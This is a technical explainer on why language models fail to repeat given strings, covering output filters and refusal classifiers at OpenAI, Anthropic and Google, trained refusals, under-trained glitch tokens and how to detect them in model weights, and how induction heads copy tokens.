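After OpenAI fixed the problem with "David Mayer", ChatGPT was asked why it had been unable to write the name. It replied that it wasn't sure and could normally mention any name, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). A model may have no information about a filter that runs on its output.

OpenAI's reasons for blocking these names are less clear. The company said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, but it did not comment on individual cases. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, argues in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* that the filter dates from April 2023, after a defamation settlement with Hood, an Australian mayor. Techdirt had dismissed his explanation as speculation. The explanation fits Hood and Turley, who both complained of false claims about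 them, but Zittrain has said publicly that he never asked OpenAI to exclude him.

ChatGPT could output "David Mayer" again by 3 December 2024, when The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still failed. The article is too old to show whether OpenAI still blocks them.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a test string, ending in 64 hexadecimal digits, that made the API return a refusal, so they could check how their applications handled refusals without writing a harmful prompt. Anthropic has since removed the string from the page, and Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, notes that it no longer worked as of May 2026. A repetition test with this string would therefore have failed in 2025 because the API returned a refusal, regardless of how Claude reads or copies text.

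The real refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that look for policy violations. They can act before the model writes anything or in the middle of a reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories such as cyber harm and biological harm, and warns that harmless work can also trigger them. One category covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, including requests for a word-for-word copy. Such a request resembles a repetition test, but the text to copy comes from the model's reasoning instead of the prompt.

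A refusal can also affect later tests in the same conversation. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the refused message, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals continue. A tester who tries 50 strings in one conversation could therefore record many failures caused by a single blocked string.

Google's Gemini API has a check that may stop a model from copying text accurately. Google lists "RECITATION" among the reasons a model stops, and Google Cloud defines it as a stop after the system flags a reply for "unauthorized citations". The definition doesn't specify how long a match must be to trigger the stop or what the system compares the reply with. If the check looks for published text, an exact copy of a long passage should be more likely to trigger it than an inaccurate copy.

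The check can also stop people from working with their own files. In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, a user describes answers about such files that Gemini cut off or withheld. The same prompt led to the same result every time, so the failure was probably not random. The usage data showed that the request had used many tokens, which suggests that the model had produced text the user never received. A developer analysing legal documents had the same problem with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, so the check wasn't limited to older models.

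### Refusals learned in training

Developers also train models to decline certain requests. During post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content. These refusals come from the model's own weights. At the first position of the reply, the token that starts an apology has a higher logit than the token that starts the requested string. The model then finishes the apology and writes the end-of-text token as usual.

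Because the refusal is part of the model, it remains when someone downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere, while an external filter is left behind. OpenAI warns that developers who use gpt-oss may need to add safeguards to match the protections around the models in its own services. A hosted service could therefore fail to repeat a string that a private computer repeats exactly, even if both run the same weights.

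A tester can tell a trained refusal from an evasive reply to a glitch token by changing the string. A refusal depends mainly on meaning, so the model should also refuse similar content written with other tokens. A glitch token should cause trouble even if its text is harmless, and replacing it with a different token of similar meaning should fix the problem.

### Telling the causes apart

An API usually returns a stop reason, a short code that records why generation ended. The code and the returned text together can rule out many explanations for a failed repetition. The table uses the codes for Claude and Gemini.

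| Cause | Text received | Stop reason or error | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossy conversion | A copy with regular changes | Normal end | Encode and decode the string without running the model |
| Rejected input | None | Error, such as code 400 | Look for a validation message |
| Output filter | None, or only the beginning | "refusal" for Claude; "RECITATION" or "SAFETY" for Gemini | Look for tokens that the user never received |
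| Trained refusal | A sentence declining the request | Normal end | Try other strings with similar content |
| Glitch token | Another word, an evasive reply or nothing | Normal end | Replace the token and keep the rest of the prompt |
| Loop | Long repetition | Token or context limit | Inspect the text before the limit |

According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the API returns Claude's classifier refusals as successful responses with HTTP status code 200, so a tester who monitors only for errors would miss them. Refusals in which the model itself writes an apology are harder to detect because they have no special code, and the tester has to recognise them from the text.

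An empty response with a normal stop reason suggests that the model itself ended its turn, but it doesn't prove that the model encountered a glitch token. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes returns an empty response of two or three tokens, typically after receiving a tool result.

Partial output helps only if the tester sees it as it arrives. Suppose a reply correctly repeats the first 80 words of a 200-word string, then stops with the code "refusal". The model was copying the string until a classifier intervened, but without streaming, the tester may never see those 80 words. ChatGPT's name filter had a similar effect even with streaming, because the app deleted text it had already shown.

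Comparing an app with an API can locate a filter, as it did for "David Mayer", but the comparison is fair only if both run the same model with the same settings. Apps often add their own system prompt, which can also make their replies differ from the API's. A single line of system prompt was enough to stop Opus 5's strange replies to three hyphens.

The reply may even come from another model. Developers can set up Claude's API so that a second model answers when a classifier declines a request. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Fable 5 declines and Claude Opus 4.8 replies, with a normal stop reason. Later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it, but a tester who doesn't check that field could credit Fable 5 with a copy that Opus 4.8 made.

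## Vocabulary entries that training barely touched

An unrelated word or an empty reply with a normal stop reason suggests a problem in the model itself, often with a token that was rare or absent in its training data. Land and Bartolo found such under-trained tokens in every model they tested. BPE gives entries only to frequent strings, but a string can be frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer and rare in the text used to train the model. A string can also be frequent because a single document repeats it many times, or it can occur almost only inside a longer string that has its own entry.

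### How rare strings get an entry

Reddit usernames are the best-known result of a mismatch between the two sets of text. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" are usernames of members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people post ever larger whole numbers, and " davidjl" is the first part of another member's username, davidjl123. The names probably became tokens because the text used to build GPT-2's tokenizer included the forum's chart of its most active counters. Other odd tokens come from logs of the games Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program. The models' behavior suggests that OpenAI left most text of this kind out of the training data.

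One document can be enough to create a token, because BPE counts how often a pair of units occurs in total, not how many documents contain it. Suppose a word occurs once in each of 900 documents, while a meaningless placeholder occurs 1,000 times in one document. BPE merges the pieces of the placeholder first. If the model's training text lacks that document, the placeholder's count drops from 1,000 to zero, while the word loses at most one of its 900 occurrences.

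This happened in StarCoder2, whose developers published the text used to build its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace some strange entries to their sources. Several long tokens came from a document that illustrated the maximum length of a Java variable name by repeating a long run of placeholder Latin starting with "Loremipum", a misspelling of "Lorem ipsum". A document full of encoded data produced "BjKPZFq". A file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German.

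In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) reconstructed the merges behind one of the placeholder tokens, number 48263. Each intermediate merge left another entry in the vocabulary, and many of these also look under-trained. The typo makes them useless even for other programmers' placeholder text. Chizhov and colleagues also trained an ordinary BPE tokenizer on 36,052 code files. Its first 5,000 merges included "FHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants", which occur in only one project. So BPE can add such strings to the vocabulary long before it runs out of common pairs.

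Leftover fragments appear even when the two sets of text are identical, because BPE keeps the shorter units it merges into longer ones. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, *es* was the first merge, with nine occurrences. All nine come before a *t*, so the second merge turns them into *est*, and the third turns every *est* into *est·*. The tokenizer uses only 9 of its 21 entries to encode the four sample words it was built from, so a model trained on that sample would never receive the other 12 as input.

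In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is left over from " TheNitromeFan" in the same way. The shorter token appears in the model's input only when the text has the name without "Fan". Ordinary words leave fragments too. OpenAI's newer vocabulary, o200k, contains "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY". Rakuten's Japanese model has 稲田大学, the name of Waseda University (早稲田大学) without its first character.

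Tokenizers also cut text into chunks before any merging, and the rules for doing so can make an entry rarer still. The cl100k tokenizer, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, allows a chunk to start with a punctuation mark, so its vocabulary includes "$PostalCodesNL" with the dollar sign attached. If a space comes before the string, the tokenizer splits it differently and doesn't use the entry. Simple errors add more such entries. Yi, a model for English and Chinese, has tokens such as "nConsequently", perhaps because faulty processing of the newline code \n left the *n* attached to the next word.

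In o200k, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, many Chinese entries are phrases from gambling and pornography sites. One is " 天天中彩票APP", roughly "win the lottery every day app". *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), summarizing Zeyi Yang's 2024 reporting, says the vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did not have this problem. *Problematic Tokens* (2024) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, as with the Reddit names. If that is right, OpenAI probably removed much of the spam after it had built the tokenizer. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) claims that GPT models cannot understand these tokens at all. Evidence from OpenAI's open-weight models, discussed below, suggests that this claim is too strong.

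### What training does to an unused token

During training, the model predicts the next token at each position of a text. An optimizer then reduces the error by moving each of the model's learned numbers against its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error would grow. When a token never occurs in the training text, its input vector and its output vector get very different gradients.

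**The input vector.** Consider a model with separate input and output matrices. It looks up a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the text. If the token never occurs, the error doesn't depend on this vector, so the gradient is zero. The vector can then change only through weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the learned numbers slightly at every step. In the usual version, each step multiplies the vector *e* by the same factor, so after *T* steps:

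*e*(*T*) = (1 − *ηλ*)^*T* × *e*(0) ≈ exp(−*ηλT*) × *e*(0)

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and *λ* is the strength of the decay. With *η* = 0.0003 and *λ* = 0.1, each step shortens the vector by 0.003%. After 100,000 steps the factor is exp(−3), so about 5% of the original length remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the exponent is half as large and about 22% remains.

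This kind of decay changes the vector's length but not its direction. The direction is still the random one it had before training, so it contains no information about the token's spelling or meaning.

Land and Bartolo report that the first version of OLMo, an open model, applied no weight decay to its input vectors, so those of unused tokens kept their starting length. GPT-NeoX and Pythia applied decay only to the weights in use at each step, so their unused vectors also kept their starting length. OLMo v1.7 applied decay to the whole matrix of input vectors, and its unused ones are close to zero.

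**The output vector.** An unused token's output vector changes at every step, because the softmax compares the logits of the whole vocabulary. If *y* is the correct next token, the error is −log *p*(*y*). As Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, sets out, the gradient for the logit of token *i* is *p*(*i*) − 1 if *i* is the correct token, and *p*(*i*) if it isn't. The logit is *u*(*i*) · *h*, so the gradient for the output vector is the same number times *h*. For a token that is never correct, plain gradient descent therefore makes this change at each position:

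*u*(*i*) → *u*(*i*) − *η* × *p*(*i*) × *h*

The output vector moves slightly away from *h* each time. Unused tokens start with similar probabilities, and their vectors all move away from the same *h*, so the vectors drift together. They end up pointing roughly opposite to the average *h*, which gives the tokens low logits in most contexts.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an unused token starts with a probability of about one in 50,000. Under plain gradient descent, the steps that lower its logit shrink in proportion to its probability, so they are a thousand times smaller by the time the probability reaches one in 50 million. Most language models, however, train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. A tiny but steady gradient therefore produces steps of nearly full size, and the logit keeps falling.

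Kar proves this for a simplified case in which each token has a single adjustable logit and the optimizer uses only the sign of the gradient. The logit of a token that never occurs then falls by exactly *η* at every step. Kar also trained a small language model with 4,096 vocabulary entries, half of which never occurred. The unused entries ended with a typical probability of about one in 730,000 with gradient descent plus momentum, and about one in 790 billion with Adam.

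Adam can also make a model underestimate the probability of tokens that do occur, if they are rare enough. When such a token is the correct answer, it produces a large gradient, which raises the running average and so shrinks the upward step. During the long gap before it next occurs, the average falls and the downward steps grow. In Kar's small model, tokens that occurred less than once in 20 batches typically got only about 7% of the probability that their frequency justified. A longer running average removed almost all of this bias.

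Kar leaves open whether the bias matters in large models. By his formula, the bias becomes substantial only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million, given the same short average and batches of 4 million tokens. The most under-trained tokens may well be that rare.

Adam also shifts all the token vectors together, away from zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes this to the way Adam scales each vector's steps separately. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), the shift comes from the output vectors and not the input vectors. In a model with separate input and output matrices, a shift shared by all output vectors adds the same amount to every logit, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The shared shift therefore can't explain why unused tokens are hard to write, but their additional drift can, because common tokens don't share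 it.

With tied embeddings, each token has one vector for both input and output. An unused token gets no gradient from the input side, but training still pushes its vector from the output side. The vector therefore drifts in the direction that all unused tokens share, rather than shrinking towards zero. If one of these tokens appears in a prompt, the model should be able to recognise it as unused but may struggle to tell it apart from other unused tokens. To repeat it, the model would have to overcome both this ambiguity and the token's very low logit.

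Jamba can read its start-of-text token but almost never produces it. This imbalance is possible because the model has separate input and output matrices. The token's input vector receives useful gradients because the token occurs in the input, while its output vector probably receives only gradients that make the token less likely.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

These effects leave traces in a model's weights, so a researcher can look for under-trained tokens without access to the training text. Land and Bartolo use two main indicators. The first is the length of the input vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

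|*e*(*i*)| = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²)

In models with separate input and output embedding matrices, a short input vector suggests that the token was rare or absent in training, as long as weight decay or a small starting length keeps unused vectors short.

The second indicator measures how closely a token's output vector points in the direction that unused tokens share. Land and Bartolo first average the output vectors of some tokens that they know to be unused, which gives a reference vector *u*(ref). Suitable tokens include placeholders that developers reserve for later use and the bytes F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8. They then calculate the cosine distance between each token's output vector and the reference:

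distance(*i*) = 1 − *u*(*i*) · *u*(ref) / (|*u*(*i*)| × |*u*(ref)|)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Land and Bartolo use this indicator for models with tied embeddings. They also tried removing the common shift from all the vectors before measuring the distance. In Gemma 2B, this raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310 with one method and lowered it to 2,889 with another. Neither method was consistently better across seven models.

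Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo check the candidates by testing whether the model can repeat them. They leave out unreachable tokens and partial characters, take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, and try to make the model write each token. One prompt shows 19 copies of the token and leaves the 20th for the model to complete. Another asks what the token means, after an example in which the answer begins by quoting the string. The third repeats the token several times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and if the candidate's probability never reaches 1%, it counts as confirmed undertrained.

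The prompts make the task very easy, so a token that fails is badly under-trained. But a token can pass without being well trained. One that reaches a probability of 2% isn't labeled under-trained, although a model under greedy decoding would almost certainly write something else.

Using training counts from the OLMo project, Land and Bartolo compared the indicators for OLMo v1.7 with the number of times each token occurred in the first pass through the training text. The correlation was strong across ten orders of magnitude, so the indicators track frequency in general, not just among the rarest tokens. Running the repetition check on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191. Running it on only the 993 most suspicious confirmed 175, or 92% as many, with about a fiftieth of the checks. But this is only one model, and its weight decay suits the length indicator particularly well.

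The table shows results for 12 of the models. The shares of the vocabulary are calculated from the counts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tied embeddings | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Yes | 67 / 999 | 0.13% | " RandomRedditor" |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | No | 200 / 999 | 0.40% | " SolidGoldMagikarp" |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | No | 10 / 993 | 0.02% | "FFIRMED" |
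| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | No | 178 / 993 | 0.35% | "medscimonit" |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | No | 32 / 639 | 0.10% | " Mediabestanden" |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | No | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% | "krvldkf" |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | No | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% | "$PostalCodesNL" |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | Yes | 75 / 5,012 | 0.03% | "tocguid" |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | Yes | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% | "ICTOGRAM" |
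| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | Yes | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% | " stockfotografie" |
| StarCoder2 15B | 49,152 | No | 128 / 968 | 0.26% | "Loremipum…" |
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | No | 6 / 1,280 | 0.01% | "ronicsystems" |

(OLMo's count varies between 175 and 179 depending on the indicator.)

Land and Bartolo report that under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. They test only about 2% of the vocabulary, so their method can't find more than that. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tokens tested failed the check, so there are probably many more under-trained tokens among those not tested.

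The table also contains the best evidence that the problem comes from building the tokenizer and training the model on different text. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed failing tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on GPT-J's list but not GPT-2's. GPT-NeoX used the same dataset for its tokenizer and its training, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo reuses that tokenizer with different training text, and 178 failed. The models in each pair differ in other ways, including size, but their vocabularies are almost the same.

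However, the text can't explain all the differences between models. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, yet the smaller model has four times as many confirmed tokens. Command R has 306 and the larger Command R+ only 75. In the GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, the larger model has slightly more, so size doesn't have a consistent effect.

All these rates are far below the 6.8–9.6% of entries that ten newer models failed to copy in Tang and colleagues' test. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in method. Tang and colleagues counted every wrong copy across the whole vocabulary, while Land and Bartolo tested only the entries they most suspected of being undertrained and counted only much clearer failures. Many of the entries that models miscopy may therefore be moderately well trained.

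The repetition check can also produce false alarms. A model strongly biased toward English may translate a foreign token instead of copying it. It may also drop a token's leading space, although the prompts vary in spacing and quotation marks to reduce this risk.

### The long vectors in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models made it possible to apply the length indicator to the vocabulary that contains the Chinese spam. The September 2025 analysis that reported GPT-5's Malayalam reply to an Abkhaz word also measured the lengths of gpt-oss's embedding vectors. About 936 tokens, or 0.5% of the vocabulary, had lengths of around 2. They included the reserved special tokens and the bytes F5 to FF, as we would expect for unused entries.

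The Chinese spam tokens had much longer vectors. The vector for "这里只有精品" ("only fine things here") had a length of 212.4, and the one for "彩娱乐彩票", a lottery phrase, had a length of 207.7. Both were among the longest for tokens outside the basic English character set, along with those for several Abkhaz words. They were nearly as long as the longest English token's vector, which was 246.7 for " accordingly". If the spam tokens had never appeared in training, weight decay should have shrunk their vectors to the same length as those of the other unused tokens.

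To test whether the models knew these tokens, the analyst selected about 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and the two gpt-oss models to translate each one into English and name its language. Each model got four attempts per token. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

The published table lists 49 tokens. GPT-5 translated 18 of them correctly in all four attempts and 19 in none. All five models got full marks on two tokens, one of which was "铁血网", the name of a Chinese nationalist website. On 11 tokens, no model gave a correct answer.

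A correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in training, because the model receives only an ID and can't work out the meaning from the characters. Correct translations therefore count against the claim that GPT models can't understand any of the spam tokens, though the many failures show that the models learned some of them poorly. A failure is weaker evidence that the token was absent from training, because the token may have appeared a few times without the model learning what it means.

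The analyst also searched for the phrases on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that the recognised ones generally had more hits. Some hits came from spam pages and others from lists of banned phrases for content moderation. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.448 between the number of hits and the number of correct answers. This is a moderate relationship, with one ranking accounting for about 20% of the variation in the other. As the analyst points out, it doesn't show that OpenAI took the phrases from GitHub, because a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere on the web too.

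One reader objected that many factors affect vector length and only experiments could separate them. Length may depend on how often a token occurred, how recently, and how large its updates were. The analyst suggests, for example, that words common in coding and reasoning have long vectors because OpenAI trained on those tasks last, leaving the other vectors more time to decay. The same reader noted that the decay argument only works if the model has separate input and output matrices. Judging by its parameter count, gpt-oss appears to have them, but the details of its weight decay are unknown.

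The vector for "彩娱乐彩票" is one of the longest, yet no model translated the token correctly even once. So although a short vector is good evidence that a token went unused, a long one doesn't prove that the model learned the token well. The Adam optimizer may be part of the reason. If a token occurs only in one kind of spam, its gradients may all point in a similar direction, and Adam gives even small gradients nearly full-sized steps. The vector could then grow long even if the token is rare in training and the model learns little about the phrase, though this is conjecture.

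### Preventing under-trained tokens

The simplest precaution is to build the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training text. Land and Bartolo also recommend that developers process both sets of text and users' prompts in the same way, because differences in processing can produce useless entries even from a well-chosen sample. If developers filter out spam only after building the tokenizer, entries created from that spam remain in the vocabulary.

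Developers can check the vocabulary before the full training run, while they can still change it freely. Decoding and re-encoding every entry reveals unreachable tokens without running a model. A small trial run can reveal under-trained tokens, because the indicators work on any model with accessible weights. After full training, developers would have to repair both the vocabulary and the weights.

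Extending an existing tokenizer can add under-trained tokens. Qwen and Llama 3 both extend OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary, and both have many under-trained tokens, some inherited and some new. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compares two ways to add Estonian tokens to Llama 3's tokenizer. Taking the tokens from a separately trained tokenizer produced more low-frequency tokens than continuing the existing tokenizer's BPE training on Estonian text.

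Matching the text doesn't prevent a single source from creating a token. Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much one document can contribute to a pair's count, and Chizhov and colleagues developed a related method for computer code. Their tokenizer records the number of repositories, or code projects, in which each pair occurs. In one version, it ranks pairs by this score instead of by frequency alone:

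score = *F* × log *R*

Here *F* is the number of occurrences and *R* the number of repositories. In the earlier example, the placeholder occurs 1,000 times in one repository, so its score is 1,000 × log 1, or 0. If the 900 documents with the ordinary word come from 900 different repositories, the word's score is 900 × log 900, or about 6,100. BPE now merges the word and skips the placeholder. The best version also multiplies the score by the number of programming languages the pair occurs in.

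Chizhov and colleagues compared the methods by training small models with 100 million parameters and vocabularies of 32,768 tokens. They ran Land and Bartolo's repetition check on the 646 most suspicious tokens of each model. With ordinary BPE, 640 failed, compared with 72 for the score above and 44 for the best version. The new tokenizers also encoded text in slightly fewer tokens. Many of the remaining failures were fragments such as "OOLEAN", which BPE needs to build "BOOLEAN".

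The method changes only how developers build the vocabulary, and the finished tokenizer works like any other. But Chizhov and colleagues tested it only on code and small models. For ordinary language, they suggest counting documents or books instead of repositories. They also suggest leaving out the number of languages, because natural languages differ much more than programming languages do.

Another option is to replace the last and rarest word fragments with common phrases. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) presents a tokenizer for English, code and 22 Indian languages that does this. It builds the first 90% of its 200,000 entries with BPE inside word boundaries. For the last 10%, it also allows merges across spaces, so a phrase such as "in the morning" can become one token. The rationale is that most useful word pieces already have an entry by then, so a frequent phrase is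 a better use of the remaining space than a rare fragment.

To test this, Rana and colleagues trained two models with tied embeddings and about a billion parameters each. One used the new tokenizer and the other an ordinary BPE tokenizer. The two vocabularies differ only in their last tenth, so the comparison isolates the effect of the phrases well. To find tokens that training may have barely touched, the researchers added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text, averaged their vectors, and looked for the real tokens closest to that average. The new tokenizer had far fewer of these suspicious tokens. However, the paper doesn't report whether the models could repeat them, so the result doesn't show how many actually fail.

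Adding phrases to the vocabulary could also make the problem worse. Chizhov and colleagues warn that merges across spaces may increase overfitting to individual sources, and code is full of long passages that one project repeats many times. A licence notice or a block of standard settings could enter the vocabulary as StarCoder2's placeholder Latin did. MUTANT forbids merges across sentence boundaries to keep the model's output stable, but a long phrase from a single source could still fit inside one sentence. Ranking phrases by how many sources contain them, as Chizhov and colleagues do with pairs in code, would address this risk more directly.

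## How the network copies a token, and how the copy fails

A model can fail to repeat an under-trained token because the token's input vector gives the model nothing useful to copy, or because its output vector keeps the token's logit too low for the model to write it. To tell these causes apart, we need to know what attention does between reading a token and writing it.

### How an induction head copies

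Each layer of a model runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices for making queries, keys and values. Induction heads are ordinary heads that learn to copy during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the rule they follow: if the context contains token *A* followed by *B*, and *A* then appears again, the head predicts *B*.

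Take the word "waxwing", split into the tokens *w*, *ax* and *wing*. This is an example from Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Suppose that the word is in the prompt and the model has just written *w*. It then copies *ax* in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token to the position after it. The vector at *ax* in the prompt now also records that *w* came just before.
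2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the newly written *w*. The query matches the keys of positions that come after a *w*, so *ax* in the prompt gets most of the attention weight.
3. The head takes the value from that position, converts it and adds the result to the vector at the current position. This raises the logit of *ax*.

The process needs two layers because the newly written *w* and the earlier *ax* have nothing in common until the previous-token head links them. Feucht and colleagues credit the discovery of these circuits to Elhage and colleagues (2021), who described them in two-layer models, and to Olsson and colleagues (2022).

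The third step can be written as a formula. Let *x*(*t*) be the vector at the source position *t*, and let *M* be the product of the head's value and output matrices. If no later layer interferes, the head changes the logit of token *v* by about:

Δ*z*(*v*) = weight(*t*) × *u*(*v*) · *M* *x*(*t*)

A copy can fail because the attention weight goes to the wrong position, the source vector *x*(*t*) lacks information about the token, or the token's output vector *u*(*v*) points the wrong way. Long, repetitive strings mostly cause the first problem, and under-trained tokens cause the other two.

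Copying the string's first token requires a different match, because the model hasn't yet written any part of the string. If the string is in quotation marks in the prompt and the model opens its reply with the same mark, an induction head can match the two opening marks and copy the token after the one in the prompt.

### How much of copying depends on these heads

To copy a token, a head must attend to the right position and then output the token it finds there. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that promote induction heads. The search worked less well when it measured only whether a head attended to the right position, and not what the head then wrote.

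*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides causal evidence that heads carry information from the source. The experiment studied heads that raise the logit of a repeated name. When the information at the name's earlier position was replaced with that of another name, the heads' output followed the new name, which would not happen if they just favoured whichever name occurred twice. This matters for glitch tokens because a head that passes on whatever is at the source can't make up for a source vector that holds no information.

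In some models, only a few heads copy tokens this way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) checked all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on repeated random tokens, and only seven both attended to the right token and raised its logit enough to count as copying it. But other heads contribute too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gave GPT-2 small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can't predict random tokens, so it can do better on the second block only by copying from the first. Freezing the output of a group of 30 heads removed 94.7% of this improvement, while freezing comparable random groups typically removed 1.9%. The result held in six models, although in the larger ones the group could include more than half of the heads in a layer.

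Copying depends on attention and also on each layer's MLP block, which processes each position separately. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the best induction head in Pythia-70m, and the model's copying score fell by 1.41. Disabling the MLP block in the same layer lowered the score by 2.16. So an induction head is essential to copying in these small models, but the rest of the network has to prepare its input and use its output.

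More induction heads don't necessarily make a model better at copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a separate component for copying had only 4 but copied random sequences better.

Larger models may also select what to copy in more complicated ways. In a test on novels, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found cases where a token had occurred several times and the heads correctly copied from one of those occurrences. That occurrence was usually neither the most recent nor preceded by the same token, so matching the last few tokens can't explain how the heads selected it.

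### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues argue that language models copy text by two routes. Token induction heads copy the next token, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. For example, when a model is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens *window*, *p* and *ane*, the token heads attend to *window*. The concept heads attend to *ane*, because models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

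To find these heads, the researchers used prompts in which a sequence of random tokens occurs twice. They ran each model once on the intact prompt and once on a version with the first half replaced, which left nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the intact run into the altered run and measured the effect:

score = *P*(token | altered prompt + head's output) − *P*(token | altered prompt)

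A token head's score is its effect on the probability of the next random token. A concept head's score is its effect on the probability of the second token in a name several tokens long, which the model would write one step later. A head that raises this probability probably carries information about the whole name. Heads had at most a third as much effect on the second token of a random sequence, so concept heads don't seem to copy arbitrary lists of tokens. Few heads scored highly on both measures.

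The researchers then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. Each task had 1,024 prompts, and each prompt contained a list of ten words to copy, translate or change in some other way. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
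| Copy English words | Still works | Still works |
| Write words in capitals | Still works | Still works |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Still works | Accuracy falls |

The model can still copy English words after either change because it can copy them by either route. Random tokens have no combined meaning, so only the token route can copy them. This also fits GPT-J's perfect score on nonsense strings, since the token route doesn't depend on meaning.

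With 32 of its 1,024 heads disabled, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase text it would otherwise have copied exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a shorter, equivalent form. The other models also rewrote the code, but their versions weren't equivalent.

The separation was less clear in two of the four models. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token heads also harmed translation. Pythia had trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and the researchers suggest that its two routes may still be partly merged.

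They compare a model without token heads to people with deep dyslexia, who can understand a written word even when they can't read it aloud correctly. One patient read "canary" as "parrot". GPT-5 seems to have made a similar error when it replied to the Abkhaz word for "population" with the Malayalam word for "people".

Another of their experiments makes this comparison more plausible. They recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b processed a prompt for translating a Spanish word into Italian, then inserted those outputs while it processed a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. A different group of heads controlled the output language. A model can therefore copy a meaning but get the language wrong, which may be what happened in GPT-5.

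None of these experiments tested glitch tokens. Feucht and colleagues took their random tokens from ordinary documents so that under-trained ones wouldn't distort the results. The experiments show what happens when the copying heads fail on well-trained tokens. With a glitch token, the heads may work normally but receive a bad input.

### A toy example

This example uses made-up numbers. The vocabulary has three tokens, *cat*, *dog* and an under-trained token *X*, and each vector has two numbers. The copying circuit attends to the correct token and multiplies that token's input vector by 5 to give *h*. Each logit is the dot product of *h* with a token's output vector.

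| Token | Input vector | Output vector |
|---|---|---|
| *cat* | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| *dog* | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| *X* | (0.05, 0.04) | (−1, −1) |

To repeat *cat*, the circuit produces *h* = (5, 0). The logits are 10 for *cat*, 0 for *dog* and −5 for *X*, so *cat* has a probability above 99.99%.

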